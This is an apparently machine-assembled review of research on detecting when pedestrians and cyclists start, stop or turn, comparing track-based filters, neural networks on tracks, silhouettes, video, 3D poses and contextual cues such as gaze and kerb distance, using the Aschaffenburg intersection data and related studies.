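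Two studies from Gavrila's group at the carmaker Daimler suggest that prediction from positions alone is weakest when a pedestrian changes between walking and stopping. In the 2014 study, *Will the pedestrian cross?*, filters that used only positions predicted steady walking about as well as richer methods did. Around a stop, their position forecasts up to 0.77 seconds ahead were 10 to 50 centimetres less accurate than those of the richer methods. A 2011 paper whose title begins with the same question tested how well a position-only IMM filter, a system that also used motion in the video, and human observers could tell walking from stopping. The humans did best and the system using video motion came second, so the recordings contained clues that the positions did not.

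### A network fed with the shape of the movement

Goldhammer and colleagues replaced the fixed models with a neural network that learns from recordings what a start and a stop look like. It still uses only the track. Their method, PolyMLP, has five steps.

The program first converts positions into forward and sideways speeds in the person's own frame. A start towards the north then looks the same as a start towards the east, and the network needs no map.

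It then smooths both series, because small position errors become large speed errors. If the measured head position jumps by 1 centimetre between two pictures taken 20 milliseconds apart, the apparent speed is 0.5 m/s, more than twice the 0.2 m/s that defines a start in most of the team's scenes. Each smoothed value is α times the new measurement plus (1 − α) times the previous smoothed value. A smaller α removes more noise but increases the lag. With α = 0.2 and 50 measurements a second, the lag averages 80 milliseconds. The team chose the values of α by optimisation.

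In the third step, the program fits polynomials to the speeds in each of two directions, one over a window of 800 milliseconds and one over an adjoining window of 200 milliseconds, which presumably holds the latest motion. Each polynomial is of degree 3 and has four coefficients, so the program ends up with 16 numbers in place of the 100 speeds measured in one second. The team used a form of polynomial whose coefficients have a direct meaning, such as the average speed or acceleration in the window.

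In the last example, 0.2 seconds after the woman began to move, her average speed and acceleration were close to zero in the long window, but 0.2 m/s and 2 m/s² in the short one. A network can learn to recognise a start from this contrast, whereas the two-model filter in the example still gave walking a probability of 0.1%.

The fourth step feeds the 16 numbers, scaled to a common range, into the network, which has one output each for waiting, starting, moving and stopping. During training, the target was 1 for the person's actual state and 0 for the other three. The outputs may not add up to 1, so a planner that needs probabilities has to rescale them first.

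Finally, the program adds up the scores for starting, moving and stopping, and reports a start if the sum passes a threshold. It reports a stop in the same way, using the scores for stopping and waiting. The team also trained a simpler network with one output for starts and one for stops, and it performed about equally well.

The polynomials improved accuracy only slightly, since feeding the speeds directly into the network gave results 0 to 5% worse. Their practical advantages are that the network has few inputs, trains in 12 minutes on a desktop computer, and does not depend on a particular camera's frame rate.

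### The Aschaffenburg recordings

All the data came from one public intersection in Aschaffenburg, Germany, with two pavements, two pedestrian crossings and a marked bicycle lane. Two high-resolution cameras tracked people's heads. The team also mounted eight simpler cameras and 14 laser scanners on lamp posts and traffic lights, 4 to 11 metres up, so that people rarely blocked one another from view.

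The pedestrian set contains 1,068 scenes of 4 to 10 seconds each: 336 of people starting to walk, 185 of people stopping, 288 of people who kept walking and 259 of people who stood waiting, mostly for a green light. The team trained on 747 scenes and tested on the other 321. For the detection times, they used a smaller set in which they had marked heel movements by hand from the video, with 40 starts and 35 stops for testing.

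The cyclist set contains 494 scenes, including 197 starts and 78 stops. Cyclists need more room to speed up and slow down, so laser scanners tracked those who left the view of the main cameras, though with coarser measurements. For these scenes, Goldhammer and colleagues report position forecast errors but no detection times. TH Aschaffenburg, the university that publishes the recordings, lists 464 cyclist tracks and a scanner rate of 12.5 measurements a second. At that rate, the 80 milliseconds between positions are too long to reveal a gain of a few hundredths of a second. The university has since described a larger set of 1,746 cyclist tracks with labels for waiting, the first movement of a start, turning and hand signals.

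These conditions were favourable because the cameras were stationary, viewed the scene from above and located heads to within 3 centimetres, and the training and test scenes came from the same intersection.

### What the network recognised, and when

The network recognised starts on average 130 milliseconds after the heel left the ground. The IMM filter, tuned on the same data, took 160 milliseconds at the same error rate. A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 centimetres in that 30-millisecond difference. A video-based recogniser in the same study was faster than both.

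The gain was larger for stops. The network reported them 1.4 seconds before the last heel came down, 0.4 seconds earlier than the filter. Goldhammer and colleagues' filter still had a lead of about one second, while the filter of Kooij and colleagues rated standing as more likely than walking only once the pedestrian had reached the kerb. Much of this difference probably comes from the threshold. Goldhammer and colleagues' filter was most accurate on stops when it reported one as soon as the probability of walking fell below 98.9%, whereas the curves of Kooij and colleagues show when it fell below 50%.

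The network's and the filter's frame-by-frame classification rates are close, although Goldhammer and colleagues describe the network's as substantially higher. In scenes with starts, the network classified 98.2% of frames correctly and the filter 98.0%. In scenes with stops, the figures were 93.8% and 92.5%. Most frames show somebody clearly standing or clearly walking, which either method can recognise, so a delay of a few frames at the transition barely changes these percentages.

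The network labelled 88.6% of the frames in the 321 test scenes correctly, but the separate results for the four states are more informative. The table shows how it labelled the frames, with one column for each true state.

| Network's label | Really waiting | Really starting | Really walking | Really stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled waiting | **98.6%** | 11.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Labelled starting | 0.7% | **77.1%** | 4.8% | 2.2% |
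| Labelled walking | 0.0% | 8.8% | **88.1%** | 34.8% |
| Labelled stopping | 0.7% | 2.3% | 5.0% | **60.9%** |

The network mistook more than a third of the stopping frames for walking. Goldhammer and colleagues explain that the beginning of a stop is hard to distinguish from the ordinary changes of speed when people walk, cross a road or turn a corner. The labels are part of the problem. The team defined a start as ending at a speed peak and labelled stops the same way in reverse, so a stop would begin at a speed peak. At that point nothing in the track distinguishes someone about to slow down from someone who will carry on, so the label depends on later movement that a system on the street cannot know about.

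If the network labels a stopping person as walking, the car may brake unnecessarily. The dangerous errors are the 11.8% of starting frames labelled as waiting and the 5.0% of walking frames labelled as stopping, because the system then predicts that someone heading into the road will stay out of it.

A system may have to decide from a short track, because the person may have only just come into view. *Deep Learning and Statistical Models for Time-Critical Pedestrian Behaviour Prediction* (Dabrowski, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) tested how much track is needed, using 68 recordings that were also used in *Pedestrian Path Prediction with Recursive Bayesian Filters* (Schneider and Gavrila, 2013). The task was to classify each recording as crossing, stopping, starting or turning into the road. A switching filter, similar to an IMM, got 74% right from the first 10 measurements. A recurrent neural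 network, which keeps a memory of the sequence, got 80% right but needed at least 100 measurements. At 16 pictures a second, the rate of Kooij and colleagues' camera, 10 measurements would take about 0.6 seconds and 100 would take about 6 seconds.

The result suggests that a filter with built-in motion models is the better choice when few measurements are available, but the evidence is thin. The test set had only 32 recordings, and the network was trained on complete sequences, which puts it at a disadvantage on short ones. The filter's early success is also odd, since a recording of a stop presumably opens with ordinary walking and the first 10 measurements should not reveal the stop. The filter used positions relative to the camera, so it may have picked up differences in where the scenes took place. Given complete sequences, the network recognised only 23% of starts and mistook most of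 the rest for turns into the road.

### What an earlier report costs

In the table for the standing woman, lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% would make the report come 0.2 seconds earlier, but a few noisy measurements could then trigger a report while she stood still.

Goldhammer and colleagues measured the trade-off between early detection and false alarms by varying the threshold over the 40 starts and 35 stops. Their figure of 130 milliseconds applies at a precision of 90%. Everyone in the 40 start scenes eventually starts, so the system cannot miss a start, and 90% precision means that it raised a false alarm in four scenes. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the network did not detect some starts until 0.4 seconds or more after the heel had lifted. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 metres in 130 milliseconds.

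One false alarm in ten scenes is a lot for an automatic brake. At that rate, the earlier example of 1,000 people at kerbs, five of whom step out, would produce about 100 false alarms and five true ones. Each scene also includes at most three seconds of standing before the start, so the four false alarms occurred within a total of two minutes of standing at most. That is at least two a minute, which would be far too many for emergency braking but might be acceptable for easing off the accelerator.

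This count of false alarms may be somewhat too strict. The team labels a person as waiting until the heel lifts, so a detection that correctly picks up the forward lean just before that would apparently count as a false alarm. Zernetsch and colleagues avoid this for cyclists by counting a detection as correct from the first visible movement, even before the wheel turns. This let their detector reach an F1 score of 90% an average of 0.038 seconds before the wheel turned. On the same test scenes, it reached 100% only 0.144 seconds after the wheel turned, about 0.18 seconds later.

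The figures are optimistic in another respect, because Goldhammer and colleagues measured the detection times on the same scenes on which they varied the threshold, whereas on the road a designer has to fix the threshold in advance. The average also covers only scenes without a false alarm, and with 40 scenes, one false alarm more or fewer changes the precision by 2.5 percentage points. The 30-millisecond difference between network and filter is based on this small sample.

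Designers can also reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation. Quintero and colleagues accept a change of state only after six consecutive measurements agree, which takes 50 milliseconds at their rate of 120 measurements a second. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the detection is used. *Starting Movement Detection of Cyclists Using Smart Devices* allows a few when the detector only supports a position forecast, but none for other uses.

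Studies would be easier to compare if they reported both detection delay and false detections in units that do not depend on the length of the scenes. Researchers who recognise gait changes for medical purposes already do this. *RevalExo* (2026), a benchmark with older adults and patients, reports the average detection delay, the share of transitions missed within 250 milliseconds and the number of false transitions per minute. As in the traffic studies, there was a trade-off between the two, because taking the majority vote of five successive frames removed false transitions but lengthened the delay.

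## What do video and body posture add?

A track represents a person as one moving point, usually the head. When the person starts, stops or turns, some parts of the body move before that point has gained or lost enough speed for a tracking filter to detect the change.

### What the body does first

A woman standing at a kerb keeps her centre of gravity roughly above the spot where her feet press on the ground. To walk off, she has to get it ahead of that spot. She relaxes her calves and tightens the muscles along her shins, which shifts the pressure under her feet back towards the heels and briefly sideways towards the foot that will step first. Her body then tips forward and onto the other leg, and only after that does the heel lift. Treating the body as a stiff rod that tips over at the feet, the forward acceleration is roughly

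a = g × d / h

where g is 9.8 m/s², d is the distance by which the centre of gravity lies ahead of the pressure point, and h is its height. With d = 4 centimetres and h = 1 metre, a is about 0.4 m/s². After 0.3 seconds her centre of gravity has moved less than 2 centimetres. Her head, being higher up, has moved nearly 3, which is about the measuring error of the Aschaffenburg cameras. A head track can therefore barely show this phase, but a picture of her whole body may show the lean. She can hurry the phase, but she can hardly skip it.

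To stop, a pedestrian sets a foot down further ahead of her centre of gravity, and the ground pushes her back. If the centre of pressure under her feet is on average 20 centimetres ahead of her centre of gravity, she slows at about 2 m/s² and needs 0.7 seconds to stop from 1.4 m/s. The last step took only 0.38 seconds in the recordings of Quintero and colleagues, so people normally begin to slow at least one step before it, while their posture still looks like ordinary walking. This suggests that a start should show first in posture and a stop first in speed, and the experiments mostly support this.

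To set off, a waiting cyclist bends the upper body forward and pushes off the ground with one foot, so the head moves before the bicycle does. Zernetsch and colleagues cite their group's earlier finding that 29% of cyclists move their arms first. In some of the group's recordings, however, the rider doesn't visibly move until the wheel turns, so posture gives no warning of the start.

To turn at speed, a cyclist has to lean into the curve at an angle given by tan θ = v² / (g × r), where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the radius of the curve. At 15 km/h and a radius of 5 metres, the angle is about 20 degrees. To lean left, the rider moves the wheels out to the right from under the body, often by briefly turning the handlebars to the right. The first sideways movement of the wheels can therefore be in the opposite direction to the turn. Riders also give signs unrelated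 to balance. The Aschaffenburg researchers found that cyclists seldom signal a turn by hand but often look over a shoulder before turning.

### What human observers could see

In the 2011 test of *Will the pedestrian cross?*, human observers distinguished walking from stopping better than a system that used both the pedestrian's positions and optical flow from the video. Optical flow records how far and in which direction each point in a picture has moved since the previous picture. When somebody walks, the swinging leg moves a lot, the trunk moves less and the standing foot hardly moves. As the person stops, the movement shrinks and these differences fade. The system compared the recent movement with stored examples of people who had walked on or stopped, and based its prediction on the ones that matched.

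Since the humans did better with the same scenes, the recordings must have contained information that the system did not use, though it is hard to say how much. The observers only had to choose between two answers about a pedestrian who was already the subject of the clip, whereas a driver has to notice the pedestrian first. The comparison also dates from 2011, before deep networks became standard in image recognition, so it doesn't show that people would still beat a current system.

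### Silhouettes over time

In *Early detection of the Pedestrian's intention to cross the street*, Köhler, Goldhammer and colleagues (2012) combined a short stretch of video into a single picture and used a program to classify it. In later work, the same Aschaffenburg group calls such a picture a motion history image.

1. It cuts the person out of each of the last N pictures, so that every pixel is 1 inside the silhouette and 0 outside.
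2. It fades each silhouette according to its age, multiplying it by (N − t) / N, where t is the number of pictures since it was taken. With N = 5, the newest silhouette has the value 1.0 and the older ones 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.
3. It lays them on top of one another, oldest first. Each pixel keeps the value of the latest silhouette that covered it.

A person standing still appears as a plain white figure. A person leaning forward leaves a grey fringe behind the head and back, and a swinging leg leaves a grey fan. A hand moving in front of the chest leaves no trace because it stays inside the silhouette.

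Köhler and colleagues used contours in video images to detect when a pedestrian starts walking. Their program divides each image into cells, measures how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and passes the results to a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates standing from starting. Under laboratory conditions, it recognised a start within six frames (0.12 seconds) with 80% accuracy, and within the first step with 99% accuracy. Köhler, Goldhammer and colleagues (2013) say in *Stationary Detection of the Pedestrian's Intention at Intersections* that contours capture the bending of the body and the spread of the legs, and in special cases reveal a start before the whole body moves.

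Goldhammer and colleagues then ran this contour method on the same street scenes as their track-based network. For starts, it reached 90% precision about 70 milliseconds earlier than the network, or roughly 60 milliseconds after the heel had lifted. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in those 70 milliseconds. For stops, it was 0.4 seconds later than the network and no earlier than the interacting multiple model filter, though it still recognised the stop about a second before the last heel came down. It also had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared in the stopping scenes, classifying 91.4% of pictures correctly against 93.8% for the network.

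The mechanics above probably explain most of this. A standing person's outline changes shape when they begin a step, while someone who slows down over several steps keeps the outline of a walker. The advantage on starts is about three video frames, but it was measured on 40 scenes, so its exact size is uncertain.

A car has a harder job than a camera on a lamp post, because the whole picture moves. Köhler, Goldhammer and colleagues (2015), in *Stereo-Vision-Based Pedestrian's Intention Detection in a Moving Vehicle*, got around this by cutting out the silhouettes with the depth data of a stereo camera, so that they did not have to correct for the car's own motion. They tested the method on benchmark recordings from Daimler:

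- It recognised starts 0.25 seconds after the first visible movement, with an accuracy of 100%.
- It recognised stops between 0.5 and 0.125 seconds before the person stood still, with accuracies from 80% to 100%. The earlier time presumably goes with the lower accuracy.
- It recognised a walker turning into the road 0.32 to 0.57 seconds after the first visible sideways movement, over the same range of accuracy.

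A person who turns while walking at 1.4 m/s covers between 45 and 80 centimetres before the system detects the turn, so if she was walking along the edge of the kerb, she is already in the road.

### From hand-made features to residual networks

The contour descriptor reflects its designers' assumptions about what matters in the image. Zernetsch and colleagues (2018) replaced it with a network that learns its own features from motion history images, and compared the two on 394 cyclist starts at the Aschaffenburg intersection. Of these starts, 89 came from 49 test riders told where to go, and 305 came from ordinary cyclists.

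They used a residual network. In an ordinary deep network, each group of layers has to produce its whole output, and beyond a certain depth, adding layers increases the training error. A residual network adds the input x of each group to what its layers compute, so the output is F(x) + x and the layers only have to learn the correction F(x). If no correction is needed, they can learn to output zero. This makes very deep networks trainable.

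On the test scenes, the contour descriptor reached its best F1 score, 97.8%, an average of 0.506 seconds after the wheel began to turn. The residual network made no errors at 0.144 seconds. This gain of 0.36 seconds is five times what the contours had gained over the track on pedestrian starts, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. Both methods used the same images, so the gain comes entirely from using them better.

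The perfect score needs some caution because the test set was small. It held a fifth of the 394 scenes, about 79, and a detector that fails in one scene out of 30 would still make no errors on 79 scenes about 7% of the time. The team also marked the head positions by hand, so the cyclist was always in the right place in the image, which an automatic tracker would not guarantee.

Pedestrians walking past behind a waiting cyclist caused most of the problems. When the cyclist hides the pedestrian and only the pedestrian's grey trail is visible, the trail looks like part of the cyclist's movement. This affected the contour method strongly and the residual network much less. Zernetsch and colleagues' 2021 system put the rider and the bicycle in separate image channels, so a rider leaning forward on a stationary bicycle looks different from a bicycle that has started rolling. The system also used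 images from two cameras at about a right angle to each other and the last second of the head track.

### Letting the network see the video itself

Silhouettes discard all detail inside the outline, and they are distorted when the person is poorly separated from the background. *Cooperative Starting Movement Detection of Cyclists Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bieshaar, Zernetsch and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses the last ten camera images, covering about 0.2 seconds, as the network's input instead.

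A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, which lets it find patterns such as edges. A 3D convolution also slides the grid through time, so it can find changes between images. Suppose the weights for three successive images are −1, 0 and +1. A pixel on a stationary wheel with brightness values of 100, 100 and 100 gives 0, while a pixel that a spoke is moving across, with values of 100, 120 and 160, gives 60. The network learns the weights from examples.

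The network reached an F1 score of 90% on average 0.02 seconds before the wheel turned, and 98% at 0.19 seconds after. For the instructed riders alone, it reached these scores 0.07 seconds before and 0.14 seconds after. It is unclear whether this difference is due to chance or whether people set off more clearly when they know they are taking part in an experiment.

The network gave no false alarm when a waiting rider made small movements, or when two pedestrians, one pushing a bicycle, passed at some distance. It did give one when a pedestrian passed very close to the cyclist, and Bieshaar and colleagues observed that it reacted strongly to anything moving near the wheels. Its output also became noisy when a storm shook the camera. These weaknesses matter more for a camera on a car, which moves all the time, than for one on a lamp post.

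On these figures, raw video was no better than silhouettes, reaching 98% at 0.19 seconds against 100% at 0.144 seconds. The test scenes differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a more detailed input doesn't always give an earlier warning.

A network can recognise actions more easily if it is given the motion directly instead of having to work it out from the images. *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2014) introduced a network that does this by taking in a stack of optical-flow maps from several successive images. Zernetsch, Schreck and colleagues applied the idea to cyclists in *Image Sequence Based Cyclist Action Recognition Using Multi-Stream 3D Convolution*. They ran 3D convolutions over image and flow sequences, added the cyclists' past positions, and trained and tested on 1,639 videos of cyclists waiting, starting, moving, stopping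 and turning. Their method detected these actions more reliably and more quickly than one that used only positions.

In the group's further tests, using all the inputs worked best, but leaving out the track made the results only slightly worse, so the video contains most of the information in the track. A second camera helped considerably, partly because one camera could see the cyclist when something blocked the other, and partly because a start is easier to recognise from the side, where the rider's lean and the push of the foot are visible. A car approaching from behind doesn't have that view. The calculation took about 33 milliseconds on a graphics processor, roughly the time these cameras take to record one or two frames.

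### Eleven joints in place of one head

Pose methods keep the positions of the joints and discard the rest of the picture. Quintero and colleagues tested how well this can work under ideal conditions, using motion-capture recordings published by Carnegie Mellon University in which 31 people walked, started, stopped and stood. The recordings contain 302,470 poses, captured at 120 per second. For each of 11 shoulder and leg joints, the team used three coordinates for position and three for displacement since the previous measurement, giving 66 numbers per pose.

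These 66 numbers vary together, because the hip, knee and ankle of a walking leg go through much the same cycle with every stride. A Gaussian process dynamical model can therefore represent each pose as a point in a space with only a few dimensions, where a walk becomes a smooth curve. It learns one function that turns a point into its pose and another that predicts the next point. Both are Gaussian processes, which estimate a function from examples and give the uncertainty of the estimate. Far from the examples, the uncertainty is high and the reconstructed pose may be anatomically impossible.

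The team trained a separate model for each recorded movement. For every new measurement, the program then does the following.

1. It compares the pose with every training pose and scores the match as 1/(1 + α) + 1/(1 + β), where α is the sum of the squared differences in pose and β the same for the displacements. A perfect match scores 2, and a match with α = 1 and β = 3 scores 0.75. The best match for each movement counts.
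2. It weights these scores by how likely each movement is after the previous one. The same pose can occur late in a start and early in a stop. If the person was walking a moment ago, the program favours the stop.
3. It picks the model that contains the best match and searches it for a point that fits the current pose even better.
4. It moves from that point to the next and the next, turns each one back into a pose, and adds up the displacements. The result is a forecast of the path and the posture for up to a second.

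The program took 125 milliseconds to detect starts and classified 95.1% of all poses correctly. The overall accuracy mostly reflects standing and walking, which make up almost 92% of the poses. The program recognised only 61% of starting poses and 51% of stopping poses. Many of these errors are less serious than the figures suggest. The team found that the second half of a first step looks like walking, and the program usually labelled it as walking.

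Using all 41 joints lowered accuracy to 90.7%, and the share of changes from standing to starting that the program detected within half a second of the labelled moment fell from 97.9% to 71.6%. Arm swing is a poor indicator of starting and stopping, but a method that looks for the most similar pose gives it as much weight as a bent knee. Using posture without displacement also lowered accuracy, to 91.3%, because a walking person looks much like a standing one in the middle of a stride, when the legs pass each other.

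The method can make a prediction after only two measurements, although the researchers waited for six that agreed, to filter out errors. Its weakness is that it was tested mostly in a laboratory, where people moved in straight lines and the recordings were almost free of noise. The researchers also tried it on a skeleton estimated from stereo camera images of a pedestrian who stopped at a zebra crossing and then walked on. It recognised the standing phase but missed the change from walking to stopping. A single sequence proves little, but it is the only test in the study that resembles a car's view of the street.

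### When the person has only just appeared

Kreß, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Pose Based Start Intention Detection of Cyclists*, studied poses outside the laboratory. They recorded 206 cyclists setting off in real traffic, using a stereo camera behind the windscreen of a moving car, and estimated a 3D pose for each image. One network received the joint positions and another only the head track. They varied the observation period, the length of past motion given to each network, from 0.12 to 1.0 seconds, because parked vehicles often hide a cyclist until shortly before a situation becomes dangerous.

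The following table puts their results beside those for fixed cameras. All times count from the first movement of the bicycle.

| Input | Camera | Observation period | Start recognised after | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes, contour descriptor | Fixed | – | 0.506 s | 97.8% |
| Silhouettes, residual network | Fixed | – | 0.144 s | 100% |
| Ten images, 3D convolution | Fixed | 0.2 s | 0.19 s | 98% |
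| Head track | Moving car | 1.0 s | 0.834 s | 97.5% |
| 3D poses | Moving car | 1.0 s | 0.699 s | 97.5% |
| Head track | Moving car | 0.12 s | 2.37 s | 93.5% |
| 3D poses | Moving car | 0.12 s | 0.668 s | 93.5% |

With a full second to look at, poses save 0.135 seconds. With 0.12 seconds they save 1.7, which is 24 metres at 50 km/h.

A short track contains almost no reliable information about speed. If each position has an error of 3 centimetres, the speed calculated from two positions has an error of √2 × 3 centimetres divided by the time between them. That is 0.04 m/s over one second, but 0.35 m/s over 0.12 seconds, which is as fast as a cyclist who has just pushed off. The network therefore can't distinguish rolling from standing until the bicycle is going much faster. More measurements in between reduce the error, but it remains far larger over a short period than over a long one.

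A pose doesn't depend on speed in the same way. A single image can show a bent back and a foot pushing against the ground. If the car misjudges its own movement or the distance to the cyclist, the head track contains the full error, but all joints shift by nearly the same amount, so the posture hardly changes.

With longer observation periods, much of the advantage of poses may come from comparing them with a weak head-track network. The same group also trained a recurrent network, which processes positions one after another, on only the head tracks from the same 206 starts. With one second of observation, it recognised starts after 0.680 seconds with an F1 score of 96.2%, which is slightly faster but slightly less reliable than using poses. Its results stayed about the same down to 0.2 seconds of observation and became considerably worse below that. The advantage of poses therefore looks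 solid only for people who have been in view for less than about 0.2 seconds.

For such people it could matter a great deal, although the times are still long. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres in the 0.67 seconds after the wheel begins to turn. The fixed cameras needed only 0.14 to 0.19 seconds, but they had a steady picture, a good angle and, for the silhouettes, heads marked by hand. It is unknown how much of the half-second gap each of these explains.

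In 2020, Kreß and colleagues extended the comparison to pedestrians and to all the basic movements, using recurrent networks that can start with a very short observation and improve as more images arrive. Poses again helped most over short periods, especially for starts, stops and turns. They helped less for standing and steady motion, which fits the earlier finding that a track describes these well enough.

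### From joints to crossing decisions

Estimating 3D joints requires a good view of the person and, in these systems, stereo cameras. *Intention Recognition of Pedestrians and Cyclists by 2D Pose Estimation* (2019) instead uses 2D joint positions from a single camera. It relies on arm signals for cyclists and on the walking pattern for pedestrians. Where riders seldom signal, as in Aschaffenburg, arm signals will identify only a minority of turns, however well the program detects them. Arm positions are useful when a cyclist does signal, though they did not help distinguish a pedestrian's start from a stop.

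Since 2025, research has mostly used posture as one of several inputs for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. The system in *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025) observes a pedestrian for half a second, or 16 images, and predicts whether she will cross within the next one or two seconds. It uses the positions of 18 joints in the image and six other inputs, including the car's speed, a map labelling each part of the scene, and estimates of distance. *STC-MGNet* (2026) links the joints into a graph, in which neighbouring joints exchange information, and then uses the camera image and the car's motion to strengthen or weaken individual features of the pose. The paper's reason is that joints alone carry no information about the visual surroundings or the car's movement.

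Such systems make a yes-or-no prediction about the next second or two. Their scores don't measure how soon after the first movement a system recognises a start, so the scores can't be compared with the times in the table. Correctly predicting two seconds ahead that someone will cross is more useful to a car than recognising a start 0.14 seconds after it begins, but it is a different task, and the prediction can depend on the surroundings as much as on the body.

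*Legs Over Arms* (2026) divides a 33-point skeleton into upper and lower body to compare how much each helps a robot moving among people forecast their paths, and finds that the legs help more. This agrees with the 11-joint result of Quintero and colleagues and with tests by Kreß's group, in which leaving out the elbows and wrists did not noticeably harm position forecasts for pedestrians or cyclists.

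*BikeActions* (Buettner, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) provides 852 clips of 3D skeletons, recorded in Munich from a sensor-equipped bicycle. They show pedestrians walking or standing and cyclists riding, signalling left or signalling right. The best of five networks classified 96.15% of the held-out clips correctly and the next best 95.38%. The test had about 130 clips, so the gap between them is one clip, and Buettner and colleagues warn that differences this small may come from the settings. Most errors confused one pedestrian action with another, or one cyclist action with another.

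A network that recognises a raised arm this well could be useful in a car too, but the test provides little evidence about sudden changes. The annotators cut the recordings wherever a person changed actions, so each clip shows a single action from beginning to end and lasts 3.6 seconds on average. They also removed waiting cyclists because there were too few, so the data contain no cyclist who sets off from a standstill.

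## Can a start, stop or turn be foreseen from gaze, gestures and surroundings?

Posture gives a warning only once the body has begun to move, but some reasons for a change of motion exist earlier. A man walking towards a kerb while a car approaches will probably stop if he has noticed the car, and a cyclist holding out his left arm will probably turn at the next junction. A program that uses these cues can raise its estimate of the probability of a change before the track shows any sign of it, although the cues only indicate what people usually do.

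### A switching chance that depends on the situation

The filter with a standing model and a walking model is one way to run a switching dynamical system, which has one equation for each mode of motion and a table of the chances of switching between modes at each time step. In the earlier example of the woman who set off from rest, the chance of switching was 1% every 0.1 seconds, wherever she stood and whatever was coming down the road. Because a fixed chance is an average over all situations, it is too low for a man who reaches the kerb just ahead of a car and too high for someone halfway along an empty pavement.

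Kooij and colleagues therefore made the table depend on the situation, which their program describes with four yes-or-no variables:

- whether the pedestrian is looking at the car now
- whether he has looked at it at any time so far
- whether the two would pass dangerously close if both kept their present speed and direction
- whether he is at the distance from the kerb where people stop if they decide to wait

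The first variable updates the second, and the other three determine the chance of switching. The program can't observe any of them with certainty, so it keeps a probability for each. It infers gaze from the direction of the head. Several classifiers, each trained on one direction, score the image of the head. If the head is far away or in shadow, all the scores are low and the estimate hardly changes. The program calculates the closest distance by extending both paths in a straight line, and it finds the kerb as a ridge in the camera's depth data.

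Because the program forecasts the man's position, it can also calculate how far he will be from the kerb at each future step. It can therefore forecast a likely stop at the kerb while he is still walking towards it at full speed.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a man walking at 1.4 m/s begins to slow at 2 m/s², the reverse of the woman's start. The program measures his position every 0.1 seconds, with the same 5-centimetre spread as before. Half a second after he begins to slow, he has moved 5 centimetres since the last measurement. The probabilities here are invented.

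1. Before the new image, the program gave a 20% probability that he had already seen the car and 50% that he is looking at it now. The scores for his head are three times as likely if he is looking, which raises the 50% to 75%. The probability that he has seen the car by now is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 80%.
2. The two paths would pass dangerously close with a probability of 90%, and he is at the usual stopping distance with a probability of 70%. All three conditions hold with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 50%.
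3. If all three hold, the table gives a 20% chance that a walker stops in this step, and otherwise 1%. The average is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 10.6% without rounding.
4. After the previous measurement, the probability of standing was 14%. It rises to 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.106 = 23%, ignoring the small chance that he sets off again.
5. A movement of 5 centimetres is 3.1 times as likely for a standing man as for a walking one. The odds of standing go from 0.23/0.77 = 0.30 to 0.92, which is a probability of 48%.

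With a fixed switching chance of 1%, the same measurements give 7%. One step later the figures are 91% and 44%. (Kooij and colleagues' program doesn't multiply the three conditions as if they were independent. It tracks all 32 combinations of motion mode and situation.)

In this example, context lets the program recognise the stop about a tenth of a second earlier. It improves the forecast more. If the stopping zone at the kerb is 70 centimetres deep, a walker spends five time steps in it. The probability that he stops there is 43% if the chance is 10.6% per step, compared with 5% if it is fixed at 1%. The program can calculate this before he starts to slow down.

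In recordings from a car, Kooij and colleagues found that the added context made position forecasts one second ahead more accurate than switching alone. The forecasts were also slightly better than those of a method that needs far more computing. They point out that a sideways error of 30 centimetres can decide whether the pedestrian appears to be in the car's path. But the experiment covered only a man walking up to a kerb in a supervised session, where the car had the right of way and he either stopped or carried on. It therefore doesn't show whether a glance helps to foresee a start from standing.

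*Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) extended the model to the car. A second switching system forecasts whether the driver will brake, based on whether the driver has looked at the pedestrian. The two systems share a variable for whether the car and pedestrian are on a collision course. In 93 encounters, context improved forecasts 1.5 seconds ahead when somebody changed their motion and made little difference otherwise. Including the driver's attention also improved the estimate of collision risk. This matters for cars with human drivers, because a warning about a pedestrian the driver has already seen is a nuisance.

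### A cyclist who may turn left

Kooij, Flohr and colleagues (2019), in *Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics*, applied the same idea to a cyclist who rides ahead of the car and may turn left across its path. The two modes are riding straight and turning left. The cues are the distance to the junction, the time until the car would overtake if both kept their speed, and whether the cyclist's arm is raised. A car closing at 5 m/s from 20 metres behind would overtake in four seconds, so a left turn would be more dangerous than if the car were 60 metres behind.

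The data consist of 51 tracks, filmed at 16 images a second from a car that followed the cyclist with no other traffic nearby. The researchers told the riders beforehand whether to turn and whether to raise an arm. They classed 35 tracks as normal behaviour, such as signalling and then turning, and the other 16 as anomalous. In nine of these the rider signalled and then went straight on, and in seven the rider turned left without signalling although the car was close.

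Pool, Kooij and Gavrila (2019), in *Context-based cyclist path prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the same cues to a recurrent network, which learns its own internal description of the situation. Its forecasts were much more accurate than the hand-built model's, with an average error of 33 centimetres one second ahead. But the comparison was uneven, because training adjusted all the network's parameters to improve the forecast, while the researchers estimated the hand-built model's parameters one at a time from labelled images.

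The same three researchers corrected this in *Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models* (Pool, Kooij and Gavrila, 2021). They tuned the hand-built model with the method used for the network, but held enough of its structure fixed that "turning" in the model still represented actual turning. Its error on left turns fell from 64 to 39 centimetres. The table shows results for predictions one second ahead, from models trained only on normal tracks.

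| Model | Mean error, normal tracks | Log-likelihood, normal | Log-likelihood, anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without cues | 49 cm | −0.42 | −9.47 |
| Network with distance to junction | 34–35 cm | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Network with all three cues | 33 cm | 0.81 | −11.48 |
| Hand-built model, tuned | 33 cm | −0.12 | −1.14 |

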